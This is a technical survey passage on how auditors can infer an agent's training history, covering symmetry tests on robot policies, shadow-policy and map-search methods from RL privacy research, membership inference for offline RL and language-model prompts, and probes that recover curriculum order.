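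Su and colleagues, for example, trained a four-legged robot to stand on two legs and turn. All three runs produced a staggered gait with one foot ahead of the other, but the right foot was in front in two runs and behind in the third. So training seems to produce an asymmetry reliably, but its direction seems to vary by chance. If an auditor averaged the signed gaps, they would partly cancel, so the auditor should report the absolute gaps as well.

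The auditor also has to decide how to pick the pairs. Searching for inconsistent pairs is better for finding faults, but the auditor needs a random sample to estimate how common they are. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used both methods to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board produces an equivalent position. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, varied by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent and by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent. A search that evolved positions to maximise the inconsistency found up to nine times as many of the serious failures.

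### Four robot tasks

The fullest application of asymmetry measurements to reinforcement-learning agents is by Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*. They wanted to train better robots, so they already knew the training history and didn't try to infer it.

They used four simulated tasks. In CartPole, a moving cart has to balance a pole. In ANYmal-Climb, a four-legged robot called ANYmal has to reach a position on top of a box, and in ANYmal-Push it has to push a cube to a target. In Trifinger-Repose, three robotic fingers have to pick up a cube and move it into a given pose. The researchers trained one set of policies with ordinary PPO and another with *symmetry augmentation*, which adds a mirrored copy of every piece of experience to the training data.

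For each task, they ran the policy 500 times on each of a set of equivalent goals, such as climbing a box in front of the robot and climbing one behind it. They define "variation" as the largest difference in average return between any two of these goals.

| Task | Variation, ordinary PPO | Variation, augmented | Return, ordinary PPO | Return, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.353 | 0.003 | −2.507 | −1.928 |
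| ANYmal-Climb | 1.022 | 0.124 | 15.544 | 17.462 |
| ANYmal-Push | 2.255 | 0.424 | 16.331 | 18.373 |
| Trifinger-Repose | 75.752 | 7.884 | 2153.343 | 2285.125 |

The variation for the ordinary policies is about 7 percent of the return in climbing and 14 percent in pushing. With augmentation, it falls to under 1 percent and about 2 percent, respectively. The augmented policies also earn more reward on every task, so the ordinary ones were losing reward through their asymmetry. The published returns have no error bars, but the variation falls by a factor of between five and a hundred on all four tasks, which noise is unlikely to explain.

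The asymmetry these numbers measure is visible in the agents' behaviour. The ordinary CartPole policy swings the pole straight up when it starts flat on the right, but lets it swing across to the other side first when it starts flat on the left. The climbing robot usually climbs in only one direction and always leads with the same leg. If it starts facing another way, it turns on the spot, climbs, and then turns again on top of the box to face its original direction. The pushing robot typically uses only two of its limbs, and turns round to bring them to the cube.

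### Two similar habits with different histories

The climbing and pushing robots both turn round to use a favourite side. An auditor who concluded that boxes and cubes had mostly appeared on that side during training would be right about only one of the robots.

The climbing robot trained on a three-phase curriculum. The first phase gave it an extra reward for moving towards the target, and the second removed that reward. In both, the robot always began facing the box. Once it was climbing successfully, the third phase started it at an orientation drawn uniformly from the full circle. Performance collapsed at first under every training method. The augmented policy recovered almost at once, because mirrored experience had already taught it to climb in other directions. The ordinary policy took much longer, and learned to turn round and use the climb it already had.

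Mittal and colleagues also trained policies with random starting orientations from the beginning. Those policies settled on climbing sideways, which doesn't work for taller boxes. Only the order of training differed, since the robot, the box and the final range of starting orientations were the same, so the curriculum evidently changed how the policies climbed. They mention this result to justify their curriculum and report no returns for it, but it's the nearest thing in these experiments to a controlled test of whether an agent's behaviour reflects how it was trained.

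The cube and its target appeared evenly all around the pushing robot, and the curriculum only moved the target further away as the robot improved. The robot still came to rely on two limbs, much as some agents in the G-shaped maze learned to approach the goal from one side even though their starts were evenly spread.

Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Baby Sophia*, report an even more lopsided case. They trained a simulated infant to watch its own hands, with rewards that treated both hands alike. It practised with each hand alone for 175,000 steps, then with both for 1.5 million. In the final tests, the left hand was visible to the two eyes 99.6 and 98.5 percent of the time, and the right hand 0.0 and 4.4 percent. Watching one hand with both eyes earned 0.5 per step, while watching both hands would have earned 2. Zarifis and colleagues think the agent explored too little to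 escape a strategy that gave immediate reward. But one hand must have practised first, and they don't report swapping the order, so the order may have influenced which hand the agent ended up watching.

Changing the curriculum can therefore change a habit, but a habit alone doesn't prove that the starting positions were biased. Retraining on several seeds could help show whether biased starting positions or chance caused it. If starting positions caused the climbing robot's preference, nearly all new agents trained in the same way should prefer to climb forwards. If chance caused the pushing robot's preference, new agents should favour different limbs. Mittal and colleagues don't report which limbs each run favoured.

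### One-sided training with and without a visible trace

In Su and colleagues' door-pushing task, the training was one-sided by design. A four-legged robot had to stand up, push open a door with its front limbs and walk through. Some policies trained on doors that opened to either side, and others on only one kind. The measure was a *symmetry index*,

SI = 200 · |X_R − X_L| / (X_R + X_L)

where X_R and X_L are the success rates on right-handed and left-handed doors. It runs from 0 for equal rates to 200 for complete failure on one side. They tested each policy in 2,000 simulated environments for ten episodes each, and averaged over three seeds.

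| Training method | Index, trained on one side | Index, trained on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 199.96 | 12.25 |
| PPO with mirrored data | 3.02 | 3.77 |
| Network built to be symmetric | 0.98 | 1.65 |

Ordinary policies trained on one side had an average success rate of 43.4 percent, which works out at roughly 87 percent on the familiar doors and almost nothing on the others. The test easily detects one-sided training here. The figure of 12.25 corresponds to a difference of seven or eight percentage points after perfectly balanced training, so an auditor who found a gap of that size would have little reason to suspect biased starts.

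The last two rows show that a developer can remove the evidence, probably unintentionally, by building or training symmetry into the policy. Such policies score close to zero whether they were trained on one kind of door or both. An auditor should find out whether the developer used such a method before drawing conclusions from a symmetric result.

Measured asymmetry also depends on the test conditions. When Su and colleagues started the robot tilted and turned by up to 15 degrees, which it had not experienced in training, the asymmetry index for the balanced ordinary policies fell from 12.25 to 3.45. The policies became more symmetric because they performed worse, with their success rate falling from 61 to 43 percent.

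Abreu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk in eight directions. When tested on all eight, ordinary PPO reached an average return of 892 if it had trained on all of them and 824 if it had trained on only two. This 8 percent drop is surprisingly small for an agent that never practised six of the eight directions, probably because the reward included a bonus for staying upright, which agents had learned to collect by standing still. An agent that stands still does equally well in every direction, so the auditor should measure progress towards the goal as well as return.

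The paper's own method nudges the policy towards symmetry during training. With it, the ant earned 2,580 after training on two directions and 2,183 after training on eight, so the narrower training left no weakness that a matched-pair test could detect.

How a developer enforces symmetry can matter when exploration is uneven. Abreu and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that is learning to navigate a maze and meets more left turns than right turns. A common penalty on the action gap pulls the two skills together, so the well-practised left turn gets worse as the right turn improves. Their method adjusts only the action in the counterpart of the state the robot has just explored. Because the robot makes more left turns, most of these adjustments bring its right turns closer to its left turns. This is a thought experiment, but it implies that an agent with a small action gap could be mediocre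 on both sides because training neglected one of them.

### False alarms

Some asymmetries come from the robot's body rather than from start states or curricula. Real robots have uneven loads and worn motors, and a policy that compensates for them should act differently on the two sides. When Su and colleagues moved their policies for standing and turning to a real robot, those trained on mirrored data succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, while those with strict symmetry built in coped less well with the robot's imperfections. For an agent trained on real hardware, a small action gap may therefore reflect good adaptation.

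Another cause is *neutral states*, which are their own counterparts (L[s] = s), like the junction of the T-maze. A robot standing squarely on all its feet can't take a first step without breaking the symmetry, because a symmetric action that lifts the right front foot must also lift the left. A policy that samples its actions can still be symmetric by choosing each side half the time, but a deterministic one must pick a side or do something symmetric, such as jump. Since networks respond similarly to similar inputs, the problem extends to nearby states.

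Abreu and colleagues exclude a state from their symmetry training if it is too close to its counterpart, that is, if

(1/n) Σ |sᵢ − L[s]ᵢ| / MADᵢ ≤ k

The state has n components, MADᵢ is how much component i typically varies, and k is a threshold that the user sets. An auditor can use the same rule to exclude neutral states from the average action gap, but shouldn't discard them, because a preference between equally good options may still reflect the agent's history.

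The network's initial weights can also make a policy asymmetric. Mittal and colleagues trained CartPole policies on mirrored data, starting from random weights of different sizes. With small weights, the initial actions were small, so each policy began close to its mirror image and stayed fairly symmetric. Larger weights led to lower returns and larger action gaps, even though the training data was exactly balanced. Adding a small penalty on the action gap restored much of the symmetry but not the lost performance.

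### When the task has no exact symmetry

If a symmetry holds in most places, the auditor can test only those places. Chang and colleagues locate the exceptions by training two models to predict what happens next, one forced to respect the symmetry and one free to ignore it. Where the predictions differ most, the symmetry has probably failed. Chang and colleagues use this method to decide where an agent in training should rely on symmetry, but it could also help an auditor choose pairs of situations to compare. Both models need experience from both sides of the symmetry, so the auditor may have to collect some in regions the agent avoids. The test runs must also stay within the symmetric region, since a later obstacle on one side would affect the return.

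Sometimes the auditor can mirror the environment along with the agent. In one of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, the floor slopes by 5 degrees, so walking left is equivalent to walking right only if the slope is also reversed. In simulation, the auditor can also swap a strong motor with a weak one. If the agent then does worse, it may have adapted to its original body during training, but this doesn't show that its starts were biased.

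Another option is to correct the action map K. If one leg is rusty and needs twice the torque, K should double the commands it transfers to that leg. Abreu and colleagues fit such corrections automatically, using a straight line for each pair of joints. In a test where they had multiplied the motor commands by factors between 0.65 and 1.35, the average error in the map fell from 0.282 to 0.031. But they fit the map to the policy's own actions, so if the agent limps out of habit, the limp becomes part of the map and shrinks the action gap an auditor wants to measure. An auditor should instead fit K to the robot, by finding which command to the right leg mirrors a given movement of the left. No correction will work when one motor is too weak to produce the movement.

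The auditor can also calculate how large a return gap the task itself could explain. Chang and colleagues prove that the best returns in the real task and in its averaged, symmetric version differ by at most

max (ε_R + 2γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

where V_max is the largest return the reward limits allow. The best returns from a state and its counterpart can then differ by at most twice this. Unfortunately the bound can be very loose. With rewards of 1.1 and 1.0 in the T-maze and γ = 0.9, it allows a gap of 1, but one cell either side of the junction the best returns are 0.99 and 0.90, a gap of only 0.09.

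It is usually more informative to estimate the best return on each side separately, for example by training a specialist agent there, and then compare how far the audited agent falls short on each side. An agent that always goes left earns 0.99 from the left cell and about 0.80 from the right, a gap of 0.19. The best returns on the two sides differ by 0.09, and the remaining 0.10 is the agent's shortfall, all of it on the right.

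## Identifying the training environment from a set of candidates

An auditor can infer little about how an agent was trained from a return gap without knowing how large a gap each possible training history would have produced. The auditor can train new agents under each history, measure their gaps, and see which of them the audited agent most resembles.

The strongest evidence that this can work comes from *How You Act Tells a Lot*, which examines whether a released policy can leak private facts about its training environment. In one early test, an agent that had learned to walk around obstacles on a grid still took the same route after the researchers removed all of them. That route only made sense on the original map, so it revealed something about where the obstacles had been.

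### Searching for a floor plan

The researchers generated 20 random floor plans of 7 by 7 cells to see how much of a map an attacker could recover. Each plan had connected open floor, walls one cell thick and a single goal. The agent sensed only distances in eight directions. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for standing still or hitting an obstacle.

The attacker could query the finished agent but couldn't see the map. For any guessed map T, however, the attacker could train a fresh agent and count the states in which it behaved like the target:

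Score(T) = Σ_s Δ(π_target(s), π_T(s))

Δ is 1 if the two policies match in state s and 0 otherwise. Some agents used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the best one. For these agents, the policies matched if they chose the same action. The others used policy gradient and sampled their actions, so the policies matched if their action probabilities were within a distance of 0.02 of each other.

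With 49 cells, there are about 560 trillion ways to place walls, far too many to try. The researchers used a genetic algorithm instead:

1. Generate a population of random maps that obey the rules for floor plans.
2. Score each map and carry the best ones over unchanged.
3. Draw two maps at random and keep the better one as a parent. Choose a second parent the same way, and make a child by replacing a stretch of the first parent's cells with the second's.
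4. Flip each cell of the child with a probability of 5 percent, and discard the child if it breaks the rules.
5. Once the new population is full, go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, report the map with the highest score.

They ran this search from eight random seeds and kept the best-scoring map. For comparison, they tried random maps and a search guided by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of cells that each method correctly identified as wall or floor.

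| Search method | DQN agents | Policy-gradient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

An accuracy of 95.83 percent means about two of the 49 cells are wrong. The fair baseline is random search, which gets well over half the cells right because each cell is either wall or floor.

Candidate maps scored higher on average for DQN agents than for policy-gradient agents, but they were less accurate. The average map for DQN agents was only about 70 percent correct, while some policy-gradient runs passed 90 percent. Many wrong maps evidently lead to almost the same choice of actions, so in an audit, a close match in behaviour is weaker evidence for a map than it seems. Action probabilities help because they rule out more of the wrong maps.

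### Comparing the agent with shadow policies

An auditor who can list the possible environments in advance does not need a search. The other method in *How You Act Tells a Lot* trains shadow policies in every environment on the list, then trains a classifier to identify the environment each policy was trained in.

The researchers tried this on three simulated robots and a racing car. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Half-Cheetah, the six candidates were a light torso, a heavy torso, slippery joints, rough joints, weak motors and strong motors. A two-legged walker had nine candidates, which differed in one setting of its body's motion. The racing car had five, which were versions of the same track with different amounts of friction.

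In each candidate environment, the researchers trained 32 agents that differed only in their random seed. Eight served as shadow policies and the other 24 as test cases. The researchers then ran every agent several times in every candidate environment and recorded the mean and variance of its returns. With six candidates, this gives 12 numbers per agent. They trained a linear classifier on the shadow policies' numbers to predict which environment an agent was trained in, then used it to label the test agents.

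| Task | Candidates | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6 | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 6 | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Walker | 9 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Racing car | 5 | 20.0% | 94.3% |

Guessing that an agent trained wherever it performs best is simpler but can fail. For example, a car trained on the normal road did equally well on the rough and very rough roads. The classifier could still often identify the training road because it used the whole pattern of returns, including how badly the car did on slippery surfaces.

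These accuracies apply when every candidate is equally likely beforehand. Suppose the classifier labels a Hopper agent "heavy torso" and its errors are spread evenly over the other labels. It gives the right label 81.3 percent of the time and any particular wrong one about 3.7 percent, so an agent trained with a heavy torso is about 22 times as likely to get this label as an agent trained in any other candidate environment. If the auditor had thought a heavy torso 5 percent likely, the label would raise that probability to about 53 percent. The real errors weren't spread evenly, since some candidates were easier to identify than others.

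### What the attacker already knew

In both experiments, the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the states, actions, reward and start-state distribution. This was sensible because they wanted to examine the worst case for privacy, but an auditor may be trying to find out the start-state distribution.

The classifier's task was also easier than an auditor's would be, because the true environment was always on the list and the test agents came from the same training procedure as the shadow policies.

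Another reason to expect lower accuracy for start states is that their frequency usually doesn't affect which policy is best, so the auditor must rely on the agent's imperfections and arbitrary choices. A heavier torso or a more slippery road can change the best policy, so even perfectly trained agents may behave differently if they were trained in different environments.

Better training could remove many of those too. The researchers expect that it would be almost impossible to infer an agent's floor plan with their method if the agent had learned to plan on any map instead of memorising one. They didn't test this, but it follows from the method, because the score can't separate maps if the agents trained on them all behave alike.

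### Checking whether an agent has forgotten

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) wanted to make an agent forget one of its training environments, for instance because the owner had withdrawn permission to use it. To check whether this had worked, they used the map search to try to reconstruct the environment from the agent's behaviour before and after unlearning.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the search recovered 50 percent of the environment before unlearning and 20 percent afterwards. Ye and colleagues take the drop as clear evidence of forgetting, but it may not be. If nearly every cell is either wall or floor, random guessing gets about half of them right, so the search had recovered little even before unlearning. A score of 20 percent would then be worse than guessing. Swapping wall and floor throughout would give a map that was about 80 percent correct, so the agent's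 behaviour may still have contained information about the environment after unlearning.

That would not be surprising, because they define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it. One of their methods trains the agent to earn as little reward as possible there while maintaining its performance elsewhere. In one grid environment, this raised the average number of steps to the goal from 19 to 56. They argue that randomness in the agent's choices would stop an observer from exploiting the low rewards, but the 20 percent figure gives some reason to doubt this.

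Such an agent fails in the environment where it trained, because the developer later removed the skill through further training, but it copes in similar environments. An auditor could easily mistake this pattern for an exploration gap.

Ye and colleagues also retrained an agent from scratch without the environment in question. The new agent performed almost as well in that environment as the original agent, because what it had learned in other environments carried over.

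### Which data did the agent learn from?

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of trajectories that someone else collected, without acting in an environment during training. The dataset's owner may want to know whether a released agent was trained on it without permission. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues developed a test for this that doesn't need a list of alternative datasets.

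The auditor trains 15 shadow policies on the dataset, varying only the seed, along with a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The auditor then takes one trajectory from the dataset and records the action each shadow policy would take in each state. The critic estimates the returns from these actions, giving one series of estimates per policy. The auditor averages the 15 series and measures how far each one lies from that average, then computes a series for the suspect agent and measures its distance from the same average. If the suspect's distance is a statistical outlier, the auditor concludes that the suspect didn't train on that trajectory.

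Du and colleagues tried this on three simulated control tasks with four learning algorithms. Using the simplest of their four distance measures, they correctly detected training on the dataset for 95 to 99.5 percent of trajectories, depending on the task and algorithm, and correctly ruled it out for 95 to 100 percent when the agent hadn't trained on it. Some of the other measures gave many more false positives.

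For each task, Du and colleagues created five datasets from the same environment by training five agents that differed only in their random seed and recording what each one did. Agents that learned from these recordings were still distinguishable. So the test can detect differences in experience as well as in physics, which is encouraging for an auditor interested in exploration.

Identification appears to work much less well on finer distinctions. Du and colleagues also split single datasets in half, trained agents on each half, and applied an earlier type of membership test to see which half an agent had used. Accuracy was between 45 and 48 percent, no better than chance, because the halves were so similar that agents trained on them behaved alike.

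This may help explain the high accuracies that Gomrokchi and colleagues reported for their attack, which used only the actions in each trajectory. Their classifier compared a training trajectory with one the finished agent produced from the same initial state. Its accuracy rose with the length of the episodes and fell when the researchers shuffled actions from different moments together. The classifier may have been detecting the style of whoever collected the data rather than the particular trajectory. That would be enough for an auditor who wants to know the general character of an agent's training.

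Some training experience has almost no effect on an agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, repeated a study that groups an offline agent's training trajectories into clusters and retrains the agent with each cluster left out in turn. On a 7-by-7 grid with ten clusters, leaving one out changed the agent's chosen action in at most about 16 percent of states on average. Leaving out one of the clusters changed no actions, so no test of those choices could show whether the agent had trained on it. The replication only partly confirmed the original study's claims, and the method needs the training data, so an outside auditor couldn't use it directly.

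### Prompts as start states

When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, each episode begins with a prompt, so the training prompts are its start states. Testing whether a given prompt was used in training is therefore similar to an auditor's task of identifying start states.

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* tests whether a prompt was used in training by comparing the released model with a copy from before reinforcement learning. The method measures how much the model's success rate on the prompt has changed and how far its responses have drifted. Given one prompt from training and one from outside, it scores the training prompt higher about 80 percent of the time. It works less well if the earlier copy could already answer the prompt reliably, because nearly every attempt then earned the same reward and there was little for training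 to reinforce. Similarly, a maze agent that could already solve the maze from a given start state would probably show little sign of having trained on it.

The test has to look at behaviour because the model writes its own answers during training instead of copying a fixed one. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Representation to Readout* that a model's behaviour on training prompts can change without a matching rise in signals based on the probability it assigns to the reference answer. *Policy Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that learn from a teacher while generating their own responses. It adds that an outside auditor could still measure the drift in responses but would lack the training information that the method's reward-based part needs.

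All this relies on an earlier copy of the model, which an auditor of a maze agent may not have. Without one, the auditor has to use shadow policies for the comparison.

### A proposal for start states and curricula

The same approach could be adapted to start states and curricula. What follows is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The auditor first writes down the candidate histories, each specific enough to run, such as "90 percent of episodes begin in the left arm" rather than "mostly left". The auditor then trains several shadow policies under each history with different seeds, using the developer's algorithm, network and amount of training as far as the auditor knows them. The shadow policies and the audited agent then go through the same tests. *How You Act Tells a Lot* used the mean and variance of returns in each candidate environment. Here the equivalent would be returns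 from each group of start states, along with the return and action gaps between mirrored states.

The shadow policies show how often each history H produces a result x like the audited agent's. This is the *likelihood*, P(x|H). Bayes' rule combines it with the *prior* P(H), which is how probable the auditor thought the history was before testing:

P(H|x) = P(x|H) · P(H) / Σ_h P(x|h) · P(h)

The sum runs over every history h on the list. The result, P(H|x), is the *posterior*, the probability of the history given the test.

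Suppose an agent in a symmetrical maze reaches the nearer reward 25 percentage points more often from the left arm than from the right. The auditor considers three histories equally likely and trains 20 shadow policies for each. In this invented example, the gap averages 0 points with even starts, 10 with starts on the left followed by even ones, and 20 with starts mostly on the left throughout. In each case the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The likelihood of a gap x is then proportional to

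exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²)

where m is the history's average gap and s is the standard deviation.

The auditor also observes that when the agent fails on the right, it crosses over to the left reward, much as the climbing robot turned round to use the climb it already knew. Among the shadow policies, 50 percent of those with even starts do this, compared with 80 percent of those that began on the left and 20 percent of those with mostly left starts.

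| History | Likelihood of the gap | Posterior from the gap | Share that cross over | Posterior from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even starts | 0.044 | 3.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| Left first, then even | 0.325 | 25.9% | 80% | 56.7% |
| Mostly left | 0.882 | 70.5% | 20% | 38.5% |

The size of the gap points to mostly left starts, but the crossing over makes a curriculum more likely. Neither conclusion is safe, since the two leading histories remain within a factor of two of each other. (Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the two results are independent within each history. If shadow policies with larger gaps cross over more often, the auditor should estimate how often the two occur together.)

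The result also depends on the prior. Suppose the developer's documentation says that starts were even, and the auditor gives this an 80 percent chance and each of the other histories 10 percent. The two tests then lower the probability of even starts to about 29 percent, which is a good reason to ask for the training logs but not enough to accuse the developer of lying.

### Where the likelihoods could go wrong

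The calculation's accuracy depends on the number of seeds used for the shadow policies. With 20 seeds, chance typically shifts the estimated average gap by about 2 points, and with five, by about 4.5. If the estimated average for the left-first curriculum were 14.5 instead of 10, the observed gap would favour mostly left starts by only 1.5 to 1, rather than 2.7 to 1.

Some agents in the G-shaped maze became one-sided even though their starts were evenly spread. If this happened here, the even-start policies might split into two groups, with gaps of about 25 points in opposite directions, averaging zero. A 25-point gap would then be quite normal for even starts, and the posterior probability of even starts, based on the gap alone, would rise from 3.5 to about 29 percent. The auditor should therefore plot the distribution of results instead of assuming a bell curve, and train enough seeds to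 see both groups.

If the auditor doesn't know the learning algorithm, they have to run each history with several plausible algorithms. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* found that a test tuned on shadow data often carried over to models of other sizes, but less reliably to models trained with another algorithm. In Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments, changing only the baseline made some agents settle on a worse arm. Averaging over algorithms spreads out each history's results and makes the histories harder to distinguish, which fairly reflects the auditor's uncertainty.

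The auditor can test whether the method works for a particular task, with little extra compute, by setting aside some shadow policies, treating each as the agent under audit, and counting how often the calculation recovers that policy's known history. If the calculation keeps confusing two histories, the auditor should report them as one possibility. For large agents, most of the compute goes into training the shadow policies, since three histories, 20 seeds and two algorithms require 120 complete runs.

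### When the true history is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, even if every one of them is wrong. Suppose the right arm was closed throughout training, a possibility the auditor didn't think of, and the finished agent shows a gap of 60 points. The posterior for mostly left starts is now 99 percent, but only because the other two candidates fit even worse. A gap of 60 is four standard deviations above the average for mostly left starts, and probably none of the 20 shadow policies trained that way came close to it.

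The outlier test that Du and colleagues used would catch this. Before comparing the histories with one another, the auditor should check whether the agent falls within the range of each history's shadow policies. If it falls outside every range, the list is probably incomplete.

The auditor can also include "something else" as a candidate. Suppose it has a prior of 10 percent and each of the three named histories has 30 percent. Suppose also that "something else" could produce any gap from −100 to 100 with equal probability. Its posterior is then over 99 percent for the gap of 60 but only about 3 percent for the original gap of 25, so including it has little effect when a named history fits. The figures depend on the range the auditor chooses, but a gap of 60 would point to a missing history under any reasonable choice.

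Neither check helps if the missing history produces ordinary-looking results. Training with evenly split starts and a slightly larger reward on the left might also produce a gap of 25 points and an agent that crosses over. The auditor would then conclude, with the same 57 percent confidence, that training had begun on the left. To avoid this mistake, the auditor would have to think of the larger reward and train shadow policies for it as well. To roughly estimate how often a missing history would go unnoticed, the auditor can remove each history from the list in turn, run the calculation on the removed history's shadow policies, and measure the share confidently assigned to a wrong history.

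## Recovering the order in which things were learned

Two agents can practise the same levels the same number of times but in a different order. To recover a curriculum, an auditor has to tell such agents apart, which is harder than working out what they trained on. *WARP* (2026), for example, uses a fine-tuned language model's weights to estimate the mixture of data it learned from. It recovers the proportions but not the order, and treats curriculum effects as a source of noise.

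### Does order alone leave a trace?

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why people and networks often learn better from simple examples first. They trained 207 small networks to sort eight patterns into two classes. A simple rule worked for six of the patterns, and the other two were exceptions. Every network had 240 trials with the same material, and only the order varied, with the exceptions concentrated late, early or spread evenly.

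By the end of training, 19.4 percent of the networks that met the exceptions late had learned only the simple rule, compared with 39.7 percent of those that met them at even intervals and 58.3 percent of those that met them early. The order affects what networks learn, but a single network's behaviour is weak evidence of the order it was trained in. If the three orders are equally likely beforehand, a network that knows only the rule has about a 50 percent chance of having met the exceptions early.

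Part of the difference came from what the networks had practised last. When Rubruck and colleagues added the same balanced block of 48 trials to the end of every run, networks trained on the exceptions late were still more accurate on them than networks trained on them at even intervals, but the gap shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. Networks trained on the exceptions early no longer did worse on them than the evenly spaced group, so accuracy on the exceptions could no longer be used to tell those two orders apart. These networks received the right answer after every trial, so uneven exploration did not contribute to the difference.

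### Six stages along a line

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) provide the clearest evidence, in *Fresh in Memory*, that a finished model can retain the order of its training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. Then they split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, with five passes through each.

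Afterwards they asked the model what each alias meant, using a form of question absent from the fine-tuning. They recorded its *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, and averaged them over each group to get six points in a space with many dimensions. They drew an axis from the last group's point to the first's, averaged over several runs and prompts, and projected all six points onto it. The points fell in exactly the order in which the model had been trained on the groups.

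This choice of axis separates the first and last groups by construction, but it doesn't force the middle four into order. Most other pairs of groups gave an axis that worked equally well, although the axes from neighbouring early-stage pairs misplaced a few points. Four runs with different aliases produced roughly parallel lines.

Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap heavily, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained *linear probes*, classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations, on some aliases and tested them on others. The probes distinguished the first group from the sixth with over 90 percent accuracy but did worse on neighbouring stages, especially early ones. The order also appeared in models from another family, and probes were about 85 percent accurate on a model with 8 billion parameters.

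Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the probes were only detecting the model's greater confidence about recent material. They trained a model in two stages and matched early and late examples, first on six statistics of the activations, such as their overall size, and then on seven statistics of the model's output, including its uncertainty. In both cases, matching lowered the probes' accuracy more than discarding the same amount of data at random did, but only at two of the last ten positions in the prompt. Statistics of the text the model went on to generate explained a few more percentage points. The probes fell to chance when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, so the signal depends on staged training, but it is still unclear what the signal consists of.

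A group's position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on an earlier group again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the recent end of the line, and some groups in between swapped places. The amount of training also matters. Making 15 passes through a group instead of five moved it further in the recent direction.

The method requires access to activations, which usually means having the weights. The auditor also has to know which items the model learned together, since the method only orders groups that are already known. Finding the axis may be easier. Because the lines were parallel across runs, an auditor with the same starting model could do a fine-tuning run and use the axis from it. The axis between the last two stages also ordered the earlier ones correctly, so an auditor might be able to fine-tune a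 released model on new material and use the resulting axis to order what it learned before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest this for the original training data but did not test it. They studied only language models, and a maze agent may have no such axis.

### Checking an order that someone has written down

An auditor who can see only a model's output probabilities can still check a claim about the order of its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, so that developers could prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. The test relies on language models retaining recent training examples better than older ones.

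For each training example x, the test computes

log(μ(x) / μ₀(x))

Here μ(x) is the probability the suspect model assigns to example x, and μ₀(x) is the probability from an unrelated reference model, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict. The test measures the rank correlation ρ between these scores and the examples' positions in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's scores can correlate with training order only by chance, so the false-positive rate is known exactly.

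The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected because language models have so many training examples. A correlation of ρ over n examples is roughly ρ√n standard errors from zero, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million examples is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability that a correlation that strong would arise by chance was at most about 10⁻⁸.

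The test revealed an apparent error in a public model's documentation. The model pythia-2.8b-deduped was labelled as trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its probabilities showed no significant correlation with the order of that dataset. They did correlate with the order of the version that still had duplicates, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

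This is close to what an auditor needs to check a developer's account, but it doesn't help reconstruct an unknown order. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a guess about which of two examples came later would be right only about 53 percent of the time.

Curricula also violate the assumption of random shuffling. Later levels are usually harder, so an agent's competence may correlate with training order because of difficulty alone. The test remains valid within a stage if the levels in that stage came in random order. But agents often train on few distinct levels, and with 32 levels the correlation would have to reach about 0.35 to be significant at p < 0.05.

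### Agents that trained with help

Some curricula vary the amount of help instead of the tasks. In *PATS*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to do household chores in a text game, ALFWorld, and to buy products in a simulated shop, WebShop. Their method, also called PATS, adds written hints to the agent's prompt while the agent is failing, revises them as the agent improves, and trims them once it succeeds reliably. They compared PATS with SkillRL, an earlier method that builds up a library of hints and normally keeps it after training. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

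| Agent and task | PATS, with hints | PATS, without | SkillRL, with hints | SkillRL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, household | 79.1% | 80.7% | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| 7B, household | 90.0% | 89.3% | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| 1.5B, shopping | 59.5% | 56.3% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| 7B, shopping | 78.2% | 78.4% | 72.1% | 70.1% |

Taking away an agent's help does not always reveal how the agent received it. The first row suggests that the test can work, since the small SkillRL agent lost 24 points and the PATS agent lost nothing. But on shopping, the small SkillRL agent did better without its hints, with large differences between runs. Shi and colleagues also tried other hint schedules on the larger shopping agent, including one that stopped changing the hints after step 50 and one that started from a ready-made library. In both cases, success with and without hints differed by less than one point, so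 this comparison would not have revealed which schedule the agent had.

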